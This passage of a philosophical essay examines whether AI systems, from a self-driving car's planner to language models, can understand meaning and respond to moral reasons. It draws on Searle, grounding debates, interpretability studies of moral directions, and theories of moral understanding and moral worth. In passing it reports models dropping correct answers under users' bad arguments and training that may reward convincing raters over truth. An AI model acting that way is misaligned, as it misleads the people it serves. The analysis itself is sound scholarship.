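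The argument rests mainly on premises 2 and 4, which support its conclusion independently. A machine that has no idea what a child is cannot decide ethically how to treat one, whether or not dignity is computable. And if dignity isn't computable, a machine would lack something it needed for that decision even if it knew what a child was.

Evans and colleagues support premise 4 by pointing out that human ethical deliberation draws on history, lifelong education and reflection about the good life. That seems right, but most people couldn't explicitly describe dignity either. They learned the concept from examples, stories and being told off. The lack of a definition is a problem for an engineer who wants to program dignity by hand, but less obviously a problem for a system that learns from examples. Evans and colleagues also move from the claim that machines cannot *determine* values to the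 claim that they cannot make ethical decisions. A nurse who took all their values from their parents and their profession determined none of them, but still makes ethical decisions on every shift.

That leaves premise 2, which is much older than self-driving cars.

### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle (1980) wrote in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them. He was responding to enthusiasts who claimed that programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the simple stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program can answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story never says so.

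Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him to match symbols by their shapes and to hand back certain symbols in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the symbols he hands back as answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the story either.

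This argument is about programs, not machines. Searle thought that brains were machines and that an artificial device with the right causal powers could also think. He denied only that running the right program is enough for thought. Evans and colleagues draw a conclusion about machines, so they also need to assume that a car or a chatbot has no relevant properties beyond its program.

The most common response is the *systems reply*. The man is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. After all, no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. Searle answers that he could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". He adds that if having inputs, outputs and a program in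 between were enough for understanding, his stomach might count as understanding things too.

The point about memorizing assumes that anything in Searle's head that understood Chinese would have to be Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a reply by the philosopher David Cole, who asks what happens when somebody outside the room asks, in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?" The answer isn't Searle's, because his memories and beliefs play no part in it. If anyone in there understands Chinese, it is someone else, created by the running program. Cole's reply therefore removes Searle's evidence that the room doesn't understand, though it doesn't prove that the room does.

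The *robot reply* matters more for cars. According to this reply, Searle is right that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, but a computer in a robot with cameras and arms might, because it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot with his rule book. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this rules out only one kind of link between a robot and the world, the kind that runs through a person handling symbols. Other links might work, although which ones is an open question.

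The encyclopedia also describes a case in which the robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his rules without knowing what the robot is doing. Searle isn't guilty, because he isn't the agent who did it. This doesn't show that the robot is guilty, but the man was perhaps the wrong place to look for understanding.

David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by applying it to cakes: recipes are purely syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to forget that following a recipe is a physical process, and so is running a program. Searle could answer that flour makes the cake crumbly, and that biology plays the same role in minds. But then the dispute is about what minds are made of, which the Chinese Room doesn't settle.

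### Meaning is one gap, reasons are another

If Fodor is right, and a robot's internal symbol for pain refers to pain, then premise 2 is false, but the robot might still be no closer to making ethical decisions.

Evans and colleagues conflate two gaps. The *meaning gap* is between symbols and what they stand for, so the question is whether "pain" in the machine refers to pain. The *reasons gap* is between representing a fact and counting it for or against an action. Here the question is whether the machine treats the pain it would cause as a reason to stop.

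Torturers have closed the meaning gap, since they know what pain is, can often tell real pain from pretence, and can predict what will make it worse. But they have no tendency to treat the victim's pain as a reason to stop. Similarly, if software could estimate pain from patients' faces, a nurse could use it to decide who needs morphine, and an insurer could use it to look for exaggerated claims. Even if the estimates referred to pain in the fullest sense, nothing about them would tie the software to the nurse's purpose rather than the insurer's.

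A machine can hardly treat pain as a reason if nothing in it represents pain, so a machine whose symbols have no meaning can't treat anything as a reason. Premise 2, if true, would therefore be enough for the conclusion.

Perhaps anyone who fully grasped what pain is would already see a reason to prevent it, but a full grasp involves much more than being able to refer to pain, and possibly involves having felt it. Semler treats the issues separately, with one chapter on whether AI systems have the mental states that intentional action requires and another on whether they respond to moral reasons. Semler answers no to both questions for the systems of early 2025, but the arguments are different, and a reader could accept one without the other.

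### A planner and a language model

The driving planner that Evans and colleagues describe fits the argument that machines only process symbols well. Its estimates of speed and position fit least well. They come from sensors, change when the world changes and can be wrong, so there is a fair case that they are about the cyclist ahead. The valence weights, which people choose, don't respond to the world in this way. Evans and colleagues suggest that machine learning could tune many of the planner's other settings from recorded driving. But engineers would first fit the formula for the ethical weights to specially selected dilemmas, so that later tuning couldn't cancel their effect.

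If somebody swapped the planner's weights for children and traffic cones, it would protect cones as carefully as it had protected children, and nothing in it would detect a mistake. The planner may have crossed part of the meaning gap, but only humans have the reasons for its weights.

A language model is a harder case. It learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, and no programmer tells it what "cruel" means or assigns cruelty a number. If people supply the meaning, they are the millions who wrote the text, most of whom had never heard of the model. The *grounding* debate is about whether a machine can get meaning from their words, and what connects a system's internal states to the things they are supposed to represent.

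Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and a system that learns from words alone has no access to those intentions. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies to the other, then cuts the cable and replies in that person's place. It does fine at small talk. But when the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, and answers "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply used to follow similar messages. When a bear chases the islander, who has only a couple of sticks and urgently needs advice, the octopus can't give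 any.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model of the time, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models do far better on such questions. That counts against the prediction that a system of this kind would eventually reveal its lack of understanding, but current models don't test the prediction properly, because most of them also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers. Their better answers also don't refute the claim about meaning, since the man in the Chinese Room gives excellent answers too.

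Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. On their view, a concept gets its meaning largely from its role among other concepts. For example, people call something a postage stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. A stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, so knowing the word can't mean knowing every object it refers to. Text contains much information about these roles because people who have the concepts wrote it.

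One of their examples of a meaningful word with no discernible referent is "justice". This is a problem for Evans and colleagues, who chose dignity and justice as the clearest cases of what a machine cannot have. If words get their meaning from their conceptual role, abstract moral words may be among the easier ones to learn from text. "Pain" looks harder, because much of what people know about pain doesn't seem to consist of knowing how the word relates to other words. So a language model might do better with "unjust" than with "hurts", roughly the reverse of the order in which children learn them.

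Other philosophers still treat reference as part of meaning but deny that each speaker needs direct contact with the thing they refer to. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has long used his name, and that language models may inherit reference in much the same way. Researchers have not settled these questions. In a 2022 survey, about half of language-processing researchers thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

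*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) sets stricter conditions. Language models work with vectors (long lists of numbers) rather than symbols, and the vectors for colour words form a pattern close to that of the colours themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this similarity is enough, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between any two sets of things. An internal state must also carry information about the world and have a history that gives it the function of carrying that information.

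Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models meet both conditions. The models get their information about the world through people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it thanks to a chain of testimony, and a language model is one more link in that chain. The function comes from training in which people rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true. A false answer then fails a standard built in by that training, and a system must be able to get the world wrong in order to represent it. They argue that CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with captions, fails the test even though it was trained on images, because nothing in its training gave it the function of getting the world right.

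The argument is weakest where it relies on human ratings. People reward answers that they *believe* are true, so the training may give a model the function of convincing them. Morality raises the same problem, because raters also reward harmless answers. A system could earn the same rewards by counting harm against an action or by keeping track of what raters dislike. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that their paper does not address whether these models understand anything, so they have shown at most that the models' words have meaning.

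### Moral concepts inside language models

Piantadosi and Hill hold that we can find out what a system means only by examining its internal states, not from its architecture or training data. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have started doing this for moral concepts.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models from four families. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they gave each model about 200 short scenarios, such as someone causing harm, and recorded its *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. They averaged these and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations,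 and that direction might represent care, for example.

They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the seven models trained only to predict text, all five directions separated the relevant posts from a baseline. Later training strengthened some directions and weakened others, but it didn't create them. This is evidence that moral distinctions can form inside a model without anyone programming them. However, the separation was sometimes faint. The paper's lower bound implies that, even at the best layer of the network, a direction could rank a relevant post above a baseline one only slightly more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

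The more telling experiment was an intervention. While a model was answering a moral questionnaire, the researchers changed its activations directly:

new activation = old activation + *α* × direction

A positive *α* pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to *α*. The researchers also broke the directions down into finer features. In one model, the features for care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. In the four models where they tried it, pushing on ten such features usually worked at least as well as pushing on the whole direction.

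In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that prompts asking a model to correct itself shifted the activations in six models along directions that the researchers could identify independently. Adding the same shift directly, without the prompt, could change a model's behaviour more than the prompt did.

These results make it hard to maintain that moral words in a language model are labels with no effect on its behavior. The LADYBIRD vacuum would behave the same if its developers rewrote every moral comment on its decision tree. But when a researcher alters the care direction in one of these language models, its answers change.

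It is less clear whether the direction tracks suffering or the way people write about suffering. A better test would use text that describes someone in danger without moral language, such as a hospital log in which a ventilator's readings drop to zero. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) treats interpretability findings as indirect evidence that models have a derivative kind of reference, taken over from human language, but denies that the findings show reference of the human kind. This view seems about right for the word "suffering" too.

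We can learn even less from the evidence about the reasons gap, because Yu and colleagues measured answers to questionnaires, not actions. The model may be representing what a caring person would tick, much as a novelist can work out what a saint or a murderer would do. Steering the model along the care direction might make it care more, or it might make it portray someone who does.

Experiments on models that carry out tasks could narrow this down, for example by testing whether the same direction makes an agent give up an easy route to its goal when that route would hurt somebody. But causal influence on behaviour would still not be enough, because the valence weight in the car's planner has that too. If an engineer turns the weight up, the car keeps further away from the child.

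## What does moral understanding add to a right answer?

A self-driving car that gives a cyclist plenty of room does what a good driver would do, even if it does so only because someone set a weight in its planner. Anyone who thinks the car still lacks something important has to explain what moral understanding would add when the behaviour is already right.

### Six abilities

In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills defined moral understanding as a set of abilities, which she sets out again in *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013). To understand why a moral claim is true, a person must accept both the claim and the reason it is true, be right about both, and be able to do six things in suitable circumstances.

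Suppose a learner driver overtakes a cyclist at 60 km/h with half a metre to spare. The claim is that this was wrong, and the reason is that it put the cyclist's life at risk to save a few seconds. If the learner understands why it was wrong, she can:

1. *Follow an explanation.* Her instructor points out that cyclists swerve round potholes, and she sees what this has to do with the gap she left.
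2. *Explain it in her own words.* That evening she tells her brother that she could have killed someone just to reach a red light sooner.
3. *Draw the conclusion from the reason.* If she had heard only that cyclists swerve and that a close pass saves a few seconds, she could have worked out that she shouldn't pass so close.
4. *Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason.* When she hears that engine noise can make horses bolt, she concludes that she should slow down for a rider as well as leave room.
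5. *Find the reason for the conclusion.* If her instructor had said only that the pass was wrong, she could have said why.
6. *Find the reason for a similar conclusion.* If somebody tells her it is wrong to hoot behind a horse, she works out that the horse might throw its rider.

The fixed-weight planner that Evans and colleagues describe would have given the cyclist more room than the learner did, but it has almost none of these abilities. It can't follow explanations or give them. It has a thin version of the third ability, because it uses the cyclist's position to arrive at a wide berth. But the result is only a steering command, and nothing in the planner amounts to a judgment that a closer pass would be wrong.

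New cases are harder for the planner. It can handle a cyclist at an unfamiliar speed or angle because the same formula covers her. It can respond to the horse only if the designers gave horses a weight, and even then it would ignore the noise, because its reward function has no term for noise. To find reasons, engineers could print out the terms of the reward and see that the closeness penalty decided the manoeuvre. That would explain what the car did, but to find out why the penalty is so high for cyclists, they would have to ask whoever set it.

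A language model can produce text that fits all six descriptions, for horses as well as cyclists. In January 2025, Semler thought this was mostly an illusion, especially for new cases. One piece of evidence was a 2023 experiment in which models often abandoned correct answers when users objected with bad arguments. Models have improved a lot since then, so that verdict needs newer evidence, but the approach is sound because a system can do each of the six things well or badly, and people can test how well it does them.

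### Taking someone's word for it

Hills uses the definition to solve a puzzle. Most people would happily ask a friend whether fish feel pain and believe the answer. It seems odder to ask the friend whether eating fish is wrong and accept a "yes" given without reasons. Hills calls such an answer *pure moral testimony*. The puzzle is why relying on it seems odd when, if the friend is reliable and right, the person who asked has apparently learned something true.

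People who refuse to defer to a friend on a moral question don't usually think the friend is unreliable; they think they ought to work it out for themselves. Reliable moral advisers may be hard to identify, but that is a weak reason not to defer, because people have just as much reason to worry about their own moral judgment.

According to Hills, a person who defers to a friend on a moral question gets the right answer without understanding why it is right. Understanding would help them with the next case, when the friend isn't there, and would let them act for the reasons that make the action right. Hills imagines a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because somebody said it was right to do so. The shopkeeper isn't selfish, and the customers have nothing to complain about, but the reasons against cheating them play no direct part in the choice. The shopkeeper is following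 someone else's directions and so isn't a "moral compass", as a virtuous person is.

Hills doesn't think deferring is always a mistake. In an example from Karen Jones, Peter sincerely opposes sexism but usually spots only the crudest cases, so he should believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist. For someone like Peter, deferring is less than ideal but better than guessing. That seems right, and it is a decent defence of the tactical approach to cars, since a machine with no moral judgment should take instructions from people who have some.

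The planner is worse off than Peter, though, because Peter has to decide whom to believe, while the planner accepts weights from anyone with permission to edit the file. Sliwa (2017) points out in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that deciding whom to believe takes moral competence. Sliwa's example is Sara, who judges badly on her own but defers to reliable advisers. To pick them out, she must be able to recognize kindness, integrity and good sense.

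Sliwa also rejects Hills's account of what a deferring person lacks. In one of Hills's cases, Mary has thought hard about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. According to Hills, if Mary is right, Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why, since she couldn't answer questions about fish or about animals reared in better conditions.

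Sliwa replies that Eleanor knows less than Mary. Mary knows that the stalls are crowded and filthy, that farms separate animals from their young, and how slaughter goes wrong, so she understands much more by the word "cruel" than Eleanor does. On this account, understanding why something is wrong means knowing enough about why it is wrong. How much is enough depends on context, as does whether a drawer full of air counts as empty.

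One objection is that nobody can reach understanding by collecting facts on someone else's authority. A student can accept every line of a proof from a trusted teacher and still not see why the theorem is true. Sliwa answers that a person can accept a sentence without learning everything the speaker knows. If a doctor reports that a mutual friend died of small cell carcinoma, another doctor learns more than a layperson who believes the report just as firmly.

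Sliwa also argues that testimony can sometimes produce understanding. In one example, Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend and can't decide whether to say so. He sees the considerations on both sides but doesn't know how to weigh them. Someone he trusts tells him that his friend's well-being matters more than the risk of hurt feelings. Samir then seems to understand why he should speak up, although he didn't reach the conclusion himself.

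Samir is a convincing case, but he had nearly everything in place before he asked. Someone who knows all about the farm but very little about why it matters is a harder case for Sliwa. The manager who designed the stalls knows them better than Mary does. He may accept, on Mary's word, that they are cruel and that cruelty is wrong. More facts about stalls wouldn't help him. Sliwa could say that he still lacks moral knowledge. That may be true, but then it matters which knowledge he lacks, and the amount explains less than Sliwa suggests. A machine can also store any number of facts about stalls.

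Sliwa seems more convincing in denying that people must be able to articulate what they understand. Sliwa discusses Julie, who is honest, caring and kind, and does the right thing in every situation she meets because she responds to what matters in it. If anyone asks her why, she shrugs and says "it's just the right thing to do". She would fail several of Hills's tests, but Sliwa credits her with deep moral understanding. Sliwa takes the capacity for moral understanding to be the ability to gain moral knowledge, whether by reasoning, perception, emotion or imagination. Julie can even give good advice. When a friend asks how to handle a quarrelsome relative, she offers no explanations but asks questions that help the friend notice things they had missed.

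### When a right act earns credit

Julie deserves credit for her good deeds even though she can't explain them. Philosophers call this kind of credit *moral worth*. Arpaly (2002) defines it in *Moral Worth* as the extent to which an agent deserves praise or blame for an action. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only for profit, does the right thing but deserves no moral praise for it.

Arpaly argues that a shopkeeper who charges fair prices out of self-interest does the right thing by accident, even if an invisible hand ensures that profit and fairness always coincide. The shopkeeper isn't responding to anything that makes fair prices right. Similarly, someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a great novel by accident. So showing that a machine never acts wrongly isn't enough to establish that it is a moral agent.

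Semler makes a similar point about chatbots whose training rewards answers that people rate highly. He compares such a chatbot's refusal to engage in racist stereotyping to a man keeping a sexist joke to himself because the women in the room would stop talking to him. The comparison may be unfair, since the same ratings would also reward a chatbot that refused because the stereotypes are insulting. Evolution likewise favored parents who spread their genes, but parents who get up at night for a crying baby usually aren't thinking about genes.

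Philosophers also disagree about what an agent has to respond to. On a Kantian view that Arpaly takes from Barbara Herman, an action has moral worth only if the agent did it out of an interest in its being right. Arpaly thinks such an interest is neither enough nor necessary. To show that it isn't enough, she describes Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. Ron would like to kill Tamara, but she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing, so he leaves her alone. He deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

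Arpaly uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to show that it isn't necessary. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing, like everyone around him, that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't do it, and he blames his own weakness. Arpaly thinks he can't do it because their time together on the raft has led him to see Jim as a person like himself. Jim's being a person is also what makes it right to help him, so Huck acts for the right reason without knowing that it is one. Arpaly would give Huck no credit if he were merely squeamish about seeing a man in chains.

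Arpaly adds that the deeper the concern behind an action, the more credit the agent deserves. Joseph Goebbels's diaries mention attacks of compassion for the victims of the Nazis, which he regarded as weakness and easily overcame. Suppose one evening he had been too tired to overcome his compassion and had let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. He would have acted against his convictions for a good reason, as Huck did, but would deserve almost no praise because his compassion was so shallow.

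Other philosophers demand more. Hills requires the agent to understand why the action is right. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, requires the agent to care about doing what is right and to know that the action is right. Huck does not know that his action is right, so on either view it has no moral worth.

Arpaly's more recent paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, argues that the two kinds of motive can't both earn credit. If a sincere wish to do right is enough to give a right action moral worth, it should also excuse people who do wrong because of an honest moral mistake. But if honestly believing that an action is right excuses someone from blame, honestly believing that it is wrong should disqualify them from praise. Eve, for example, deserves no praise for giving Sasha vitamins that she thought were poison. Huck also thought he was doing wrong, so he would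 deserve no praise either. Anyone who admires Huck must therefore accept that sincerity doesn't excuse a Nazi who honestly believes he is doing right.

The comparison with Eve is the weak point in this argument. Eve's reason for giving Sasha the pill can't have been that it was good for him, since she thought it would harm him. Huck is mistaken about morality, but that doesn't stop him from seeing that Jim is a person and acting on that. So it might be possible to hold that honest moral mistakes excuse people from blame without disqualifying them from praise.

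Arpaly offers a useful test for telling apart two motives for acting well. Diana and Deirdre both always act well. Diana wants to do whatever is right, while Deirdre cares about the things that make actions right, such as people's well-being. Then a clever teacher convinces them both that morality requires something they had rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses and says she would rather be immoral. People run a version of this test on language models whenever they try to argue one into helping with something harmful, and most of us would probably prefer the model to behave like Deirdre.

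If Arpaly is right, an agent can deserve credit for an action it can't explain. Huck is even worse at explaining himself than Julie, since the explanation he offers is false. It would be strange to hold machines to a higher standard by denying that one acted for moral reasons merely because it couldn't state them.

Explanations may still matter as evidence. Readers can judge what moves Huck from a whole novel, including a scene in which he surprises himself by apologizing to Jim. People often have much less evidence about a machine, and its account of itself may be one of the few things they can check. None of this helps the case for the planner, because it has no way of detecting that its designers left somebody out, while Huck came to see Jim as a person despite everything people had taught him.

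### Detecting, weighing and changing course

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) gives a more exact account by dividing the capacity to respond to moral reasons into three parts. For example, Aleks can walk home by a short path on which he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one on which nobody gets hurt. He has to *detect* that the injury matters morally, and he has to *treat it as a reason* against the short path. He also needs what Semler calls *regulative control*, which means that he takes the long path because the short one would injure the bystander, and would choose differently if the bystander weren't there.

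People can have some of these capacities without the others. Torturers can recognise pain without knowing that it counts. Semler mentions someone who knows that pain counts but struggles to read faces. In one of Arpaly's examples, a woman knows she promised to return a friend's book and feels guilty about keeping it, but doesn't post it because it is freezing outside.

The planner meets these standards better than one might expect. It detects the cyclist, the closeness penalty counts against passing too near her, and the car moves back when she turns off. Semler would still deny that the planner treats anything as a reason, on the grounds that it has no beliefs or desires.

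Semler holds that even someone with all three capacities might have no moral understanding. For example, a person might follow a moral rulebook that lists which features of a situation to look for and how heavily each one counts. This person detects the features that matter, gives them the right weight and changes course when they change, but has no idea why any of them are in the book. Semler suggests that this is a moral version of Searle's Chinese Room.

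If the book were complete and free of errors, understanding might add nothing to the follower's behaviour. But if a misprint gave traffic cones the weight meant for children, the follower, like the planner, would protect the cones, while someone who understood the entries would see the mistake. The follower would also be stuck whenever the book didn't cover a case, which would happen often if, as many philosophers think, no set of rules can capture morality.

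It is doubtful, though, that the follower has all three capacities. If they spare the bystander only because the book tells them to, they are acting on the book's authority, like the shopkeeper who gives the right change on somebody's say-so. If they instead care about the injury itself and use the book only to look up how much it counts, they already seem to have a little understanding, like Samir before he asked for advice. So understanding may be less separate from reasons-responsiveness than Semler's example suggests, at least if treating something as a reason means more than giving it a weight.

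### Coherent reasons

Hooker (2018) argues in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that a machine acting on coherent reasons would have to be ethical. If so, engineers could get good behaviour by making the machine's reasons coherent, without first making it understand why harm matters.

Hooker starts from the claim that behaviour counts as action only if it can be explained by the agent's reasons as well as by causes, and those reasons must be coherent enough to explain it. A mosquito's bite has causes, but nobody can sensibly explain it by the mosquito's reasons. When people hold their breath to stop hiccups, their behaviour has both kinds of explanation.

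A machine could meet this condition. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water. If the owner can routinely have conversations like this, it is reasonable to treat the robot as an agent, even if the owner could predict everything it does from its program.

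The next step comes from Kant. If certain reasons justify an action for one agent, they justify it for everyone to whom they apply. An agent must therefore be able to believe that its reasons would still make sense if everyone who had them acted on them. Someone who lies for convenience fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe the lies and telling them would be pointless. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasons contradict themselves and so can't explain the lie. The lie is then mere behaviour, not an action, and the same is true of all other unethical behaviour. On this view, a truly autonomous machine would never do wrong, because its behaviour consists of actions.

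This argument wrongly implies that nobody ever does wrong on purpose. "He lied because it was convenient" is a good explanation of a lie, even if lying for convenience would fail as a policy for everyone. The argument also gives engineers no guarantee of safety, because they would have to check that a machine's reasons passed the ethical tests before they could establish that it was autonomous in Hooker's sense. Hooker also sets responsibility aside, preferring to ask which incentives encourage good behaviour, so even if the argument worked, it would not show that these machines were moral agents in the full sense.

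The argument is weakest for machines where it deals with other people's welfare. Hooker reasons that anyone who values happiness for its own sake must, to be consistent, value it in others too. Nearly every human values happiness, but a machine might not, and it could then disregard other people's happiness without being inconsistent. A separate principle forbids agents to interfere with one another's ethical plans. This would rule out killing people, but it wouldn't require the machine to help them. A robot that valued only clean floors could vacuum around a choking child and give coherent reasons for it.

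## Can moral sensitivity be captured in rules?

If a robot kept vacuuming around a choking child, its owner could give it a rule about choking. The robot would then need a rule for children who fall downstairs, and probably another for children who are only pretending to choke. Evans and colleagues have experts mark the morally relevant features before a machine goes into use, which assumes that the experts can list nearly all of them. Aristotelian philosophers doubt that anyone could finish such a list, because they think noticing what matters morally is a practical skill that no set of rules can fully capture.

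### What a kind person sees

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) defended this view by asking what a kind person knows. A kind person notices that a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason, whereas a lioness who defends her cubs acts on instinct. McDowell therefore describes kindness as a sensitivity, something like a capacity for perception. Kind people needn't be able to describe what they perceive. They need only think of an action as "the thing to do", much as Julie does in Sliwa's example.

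This sensitivity has to cover more than feelings. A teacher who gives a prize to the pupil who earned it may upset another pupil, but what matters is that the winner has a right to it. A teacher who responded only to feelings would get this wrong, so real kindness includes some sensitivity to fairness. Because any two virtues can bear on the same situation, McDowell concludes that all the virtues are aspects of one complex sensitivity. If he is right, a company couldn't build a kind robot first and add fairness later.

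McDowell also denies that virtuous people decide by weighing, which is how the car's planner decides. Suppose a courageous person sees that she must go back into a burning house to rescue her neighbour. The size of the risk affects whether courage requires her to go in, but once she sees that she must, the danger is no longer a reason to stay outside, not even an outweighed one. McDowell says the need to rescue the neighbour *silences* that reason.

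Even if virtue is a kind of knowledge, McDowell thinks that no adult's moral outlook could be captured in a set of general principles that, together with the facts of a case, told people what to do. However carefully someone wrote such a code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike them as wrong, even though they had not changed their mind. In one of his examples, a person misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for friends explains this, but on another evening the same person might rightly put something else first. The choice depends on which fact they see as salient, and McDowell denies that anyone could rank all these concerns in advance.

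This is thin as a proof, but McDowell mostly expects readers to find the point obvious. He spends much of the paper attacking an assumption that stops them from seeing it, namely that people can act rationally and consistently only if they are following a rule that someone could state. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil told to keep adding 2 gets as far as 1000 and continues with 1004, 1008, convinced that this is going on in the same way. The pupil's earlier answers were all correct, and the pupil could misread any further explanation too. Most people agree on 1002 because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. If even arithmetic depends on a shared form of life, then depending on it more openly doesn't make ethics less rational.

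This argument is a good defence of uncodified judgment, but it doesn't show that moral judgment can't be codified. It is also hard to use against machines, because a pocket calculator shares none of our interests or feelings and still gives 1002. But the people who built the calculator do share them, and they can check its answers against a formula. If McDowell is right, they have no such formula in ethics.

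Not everyone starts from Aristotle. Groff and Symons (2023) chose his account of full virtue to study the limits of AI because it resists a straightforwardly algorithmic treatment, and they note that different moral theories presuppose different sorts of agent. Although a utilitarian can state the whole of ethics in a sentence, the utilitarian John Stuart Mill thought human affairs were too complex for rules of conduct without exceptions. The claim that everyday moral rules cannot settle every case is therefore much less controversial than the rest of McDowell's picture.

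### Should the robot call the family?

Graff (2024) uses these ideas in an argument about artificial moral agents. The argument concerns a "functionally moral system", which reliably does the right thing in some range of situations but isn't a full moral agent. Graff doesn't ask whether a machine could be a full moral agent. A good record isn't enough to make a system reliable, since the record might be luck. The system must have capacities that would carry over to new cases.

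Graff argues that moral sensitivity is one of these capacities, and takes its main features from McDowell and three other philosophers. Martha Nussbaum says rules can't fully capture it because they apply to features that can recur, while a good friend responds partly to a shared history that can't. Stuart Hampshire adds that no general description captures everything about a situation. Moral sensitivity is also a skill, a matter of what David Wiggins, following Gilbert Ryle, calls knowing how rather than knowing that. Nussbaum compares it to playing jazz and Hampshire to translating. It also resembles perception, since people often recognize what matters in a situation as they recognize a face, without working it out.

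Graff then imagines a healthcare robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. He refuses, and the robot has to decide whether to tell his family. A machine with a fixed set of rules needs some of the form

*F*<sub>1</sub>, …, *F*<sub>n</sub> → *A*

where each *F* is a type of morally relevant feature and *A* is an action. One such rule might be: if the patient refuses the medicine and this raises the risk of a lethal disease, alert the family. But whether that is right depends on whether he can still make decisions for himself and on what his family is like. They may be overbearing, in any number of ways. The programmers could add the condition that the family is "appropriately concerned", but then they need rules for appropriate concern, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and much else. The gap in the rules has only moved.

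Graff accepts that people miss things too, but thinks they are easier to correct. A colleague can point out what a nurse overlooked, and the nurse may become more perceptive in general. Programmers can correct a rule-based machine only by adding another rule, which fixes one fault but leaves the machine as insensitive as before.

Neural networks seem to avoid this problem because they extract features from raw data. In 2006 Marcello Guarini reported training one on the moral intuitions of 60 college students, and it classified new examples with some accuracy. Graff instead relies on Wittgenstein's pupil to argue against learned systems. Any finite set of examples fits indefinitely many patterns. Children usually pick up the intended one because they share their teachers' biology and much of their upbringing, can imagine being hurt, and understand a question like "How would you feel if somebody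 did that to you?" A network gets only a label marking an act as wrong, or perhaps as wrong to some degree.

Suppose the robot's patient is on a strict gluten-free diet and sometimes forgets it. From examples, the robot learns to step in when he orders bread. Then gluten-free bread comes on the market, and the robot stops him from buying that too, because it has learned to respond to the shape of bread rather than to the harm. Graff also points to image classifiers that label a panda as a gibbon after changes to the image that people can hardly see.

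Graff accepts that a learned system could in principle do the right thing as well as good human agents, or better, but objects that we couldn't reliably predict this in advance. Good test scores don't rule out a strange generalization in the next case, and the system lacks the signs by which people judge one another's moral competence, such as the reasons they give and how they give them. Graff concludes that artificial moral agents are *unlikely* to have full moral competence with foreseeable technology.

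Graff allows that machines might make moral decisions in narrow areas where designers can list nearly all the features that matter. Disaster triage may be one, since most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it. Detecting welfare fraud is not one of these areas. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to judge individual cases. Graff also allows that self-driving cars might be worth having even if they sometimes make morally wrong decisions, because they could save many lives.

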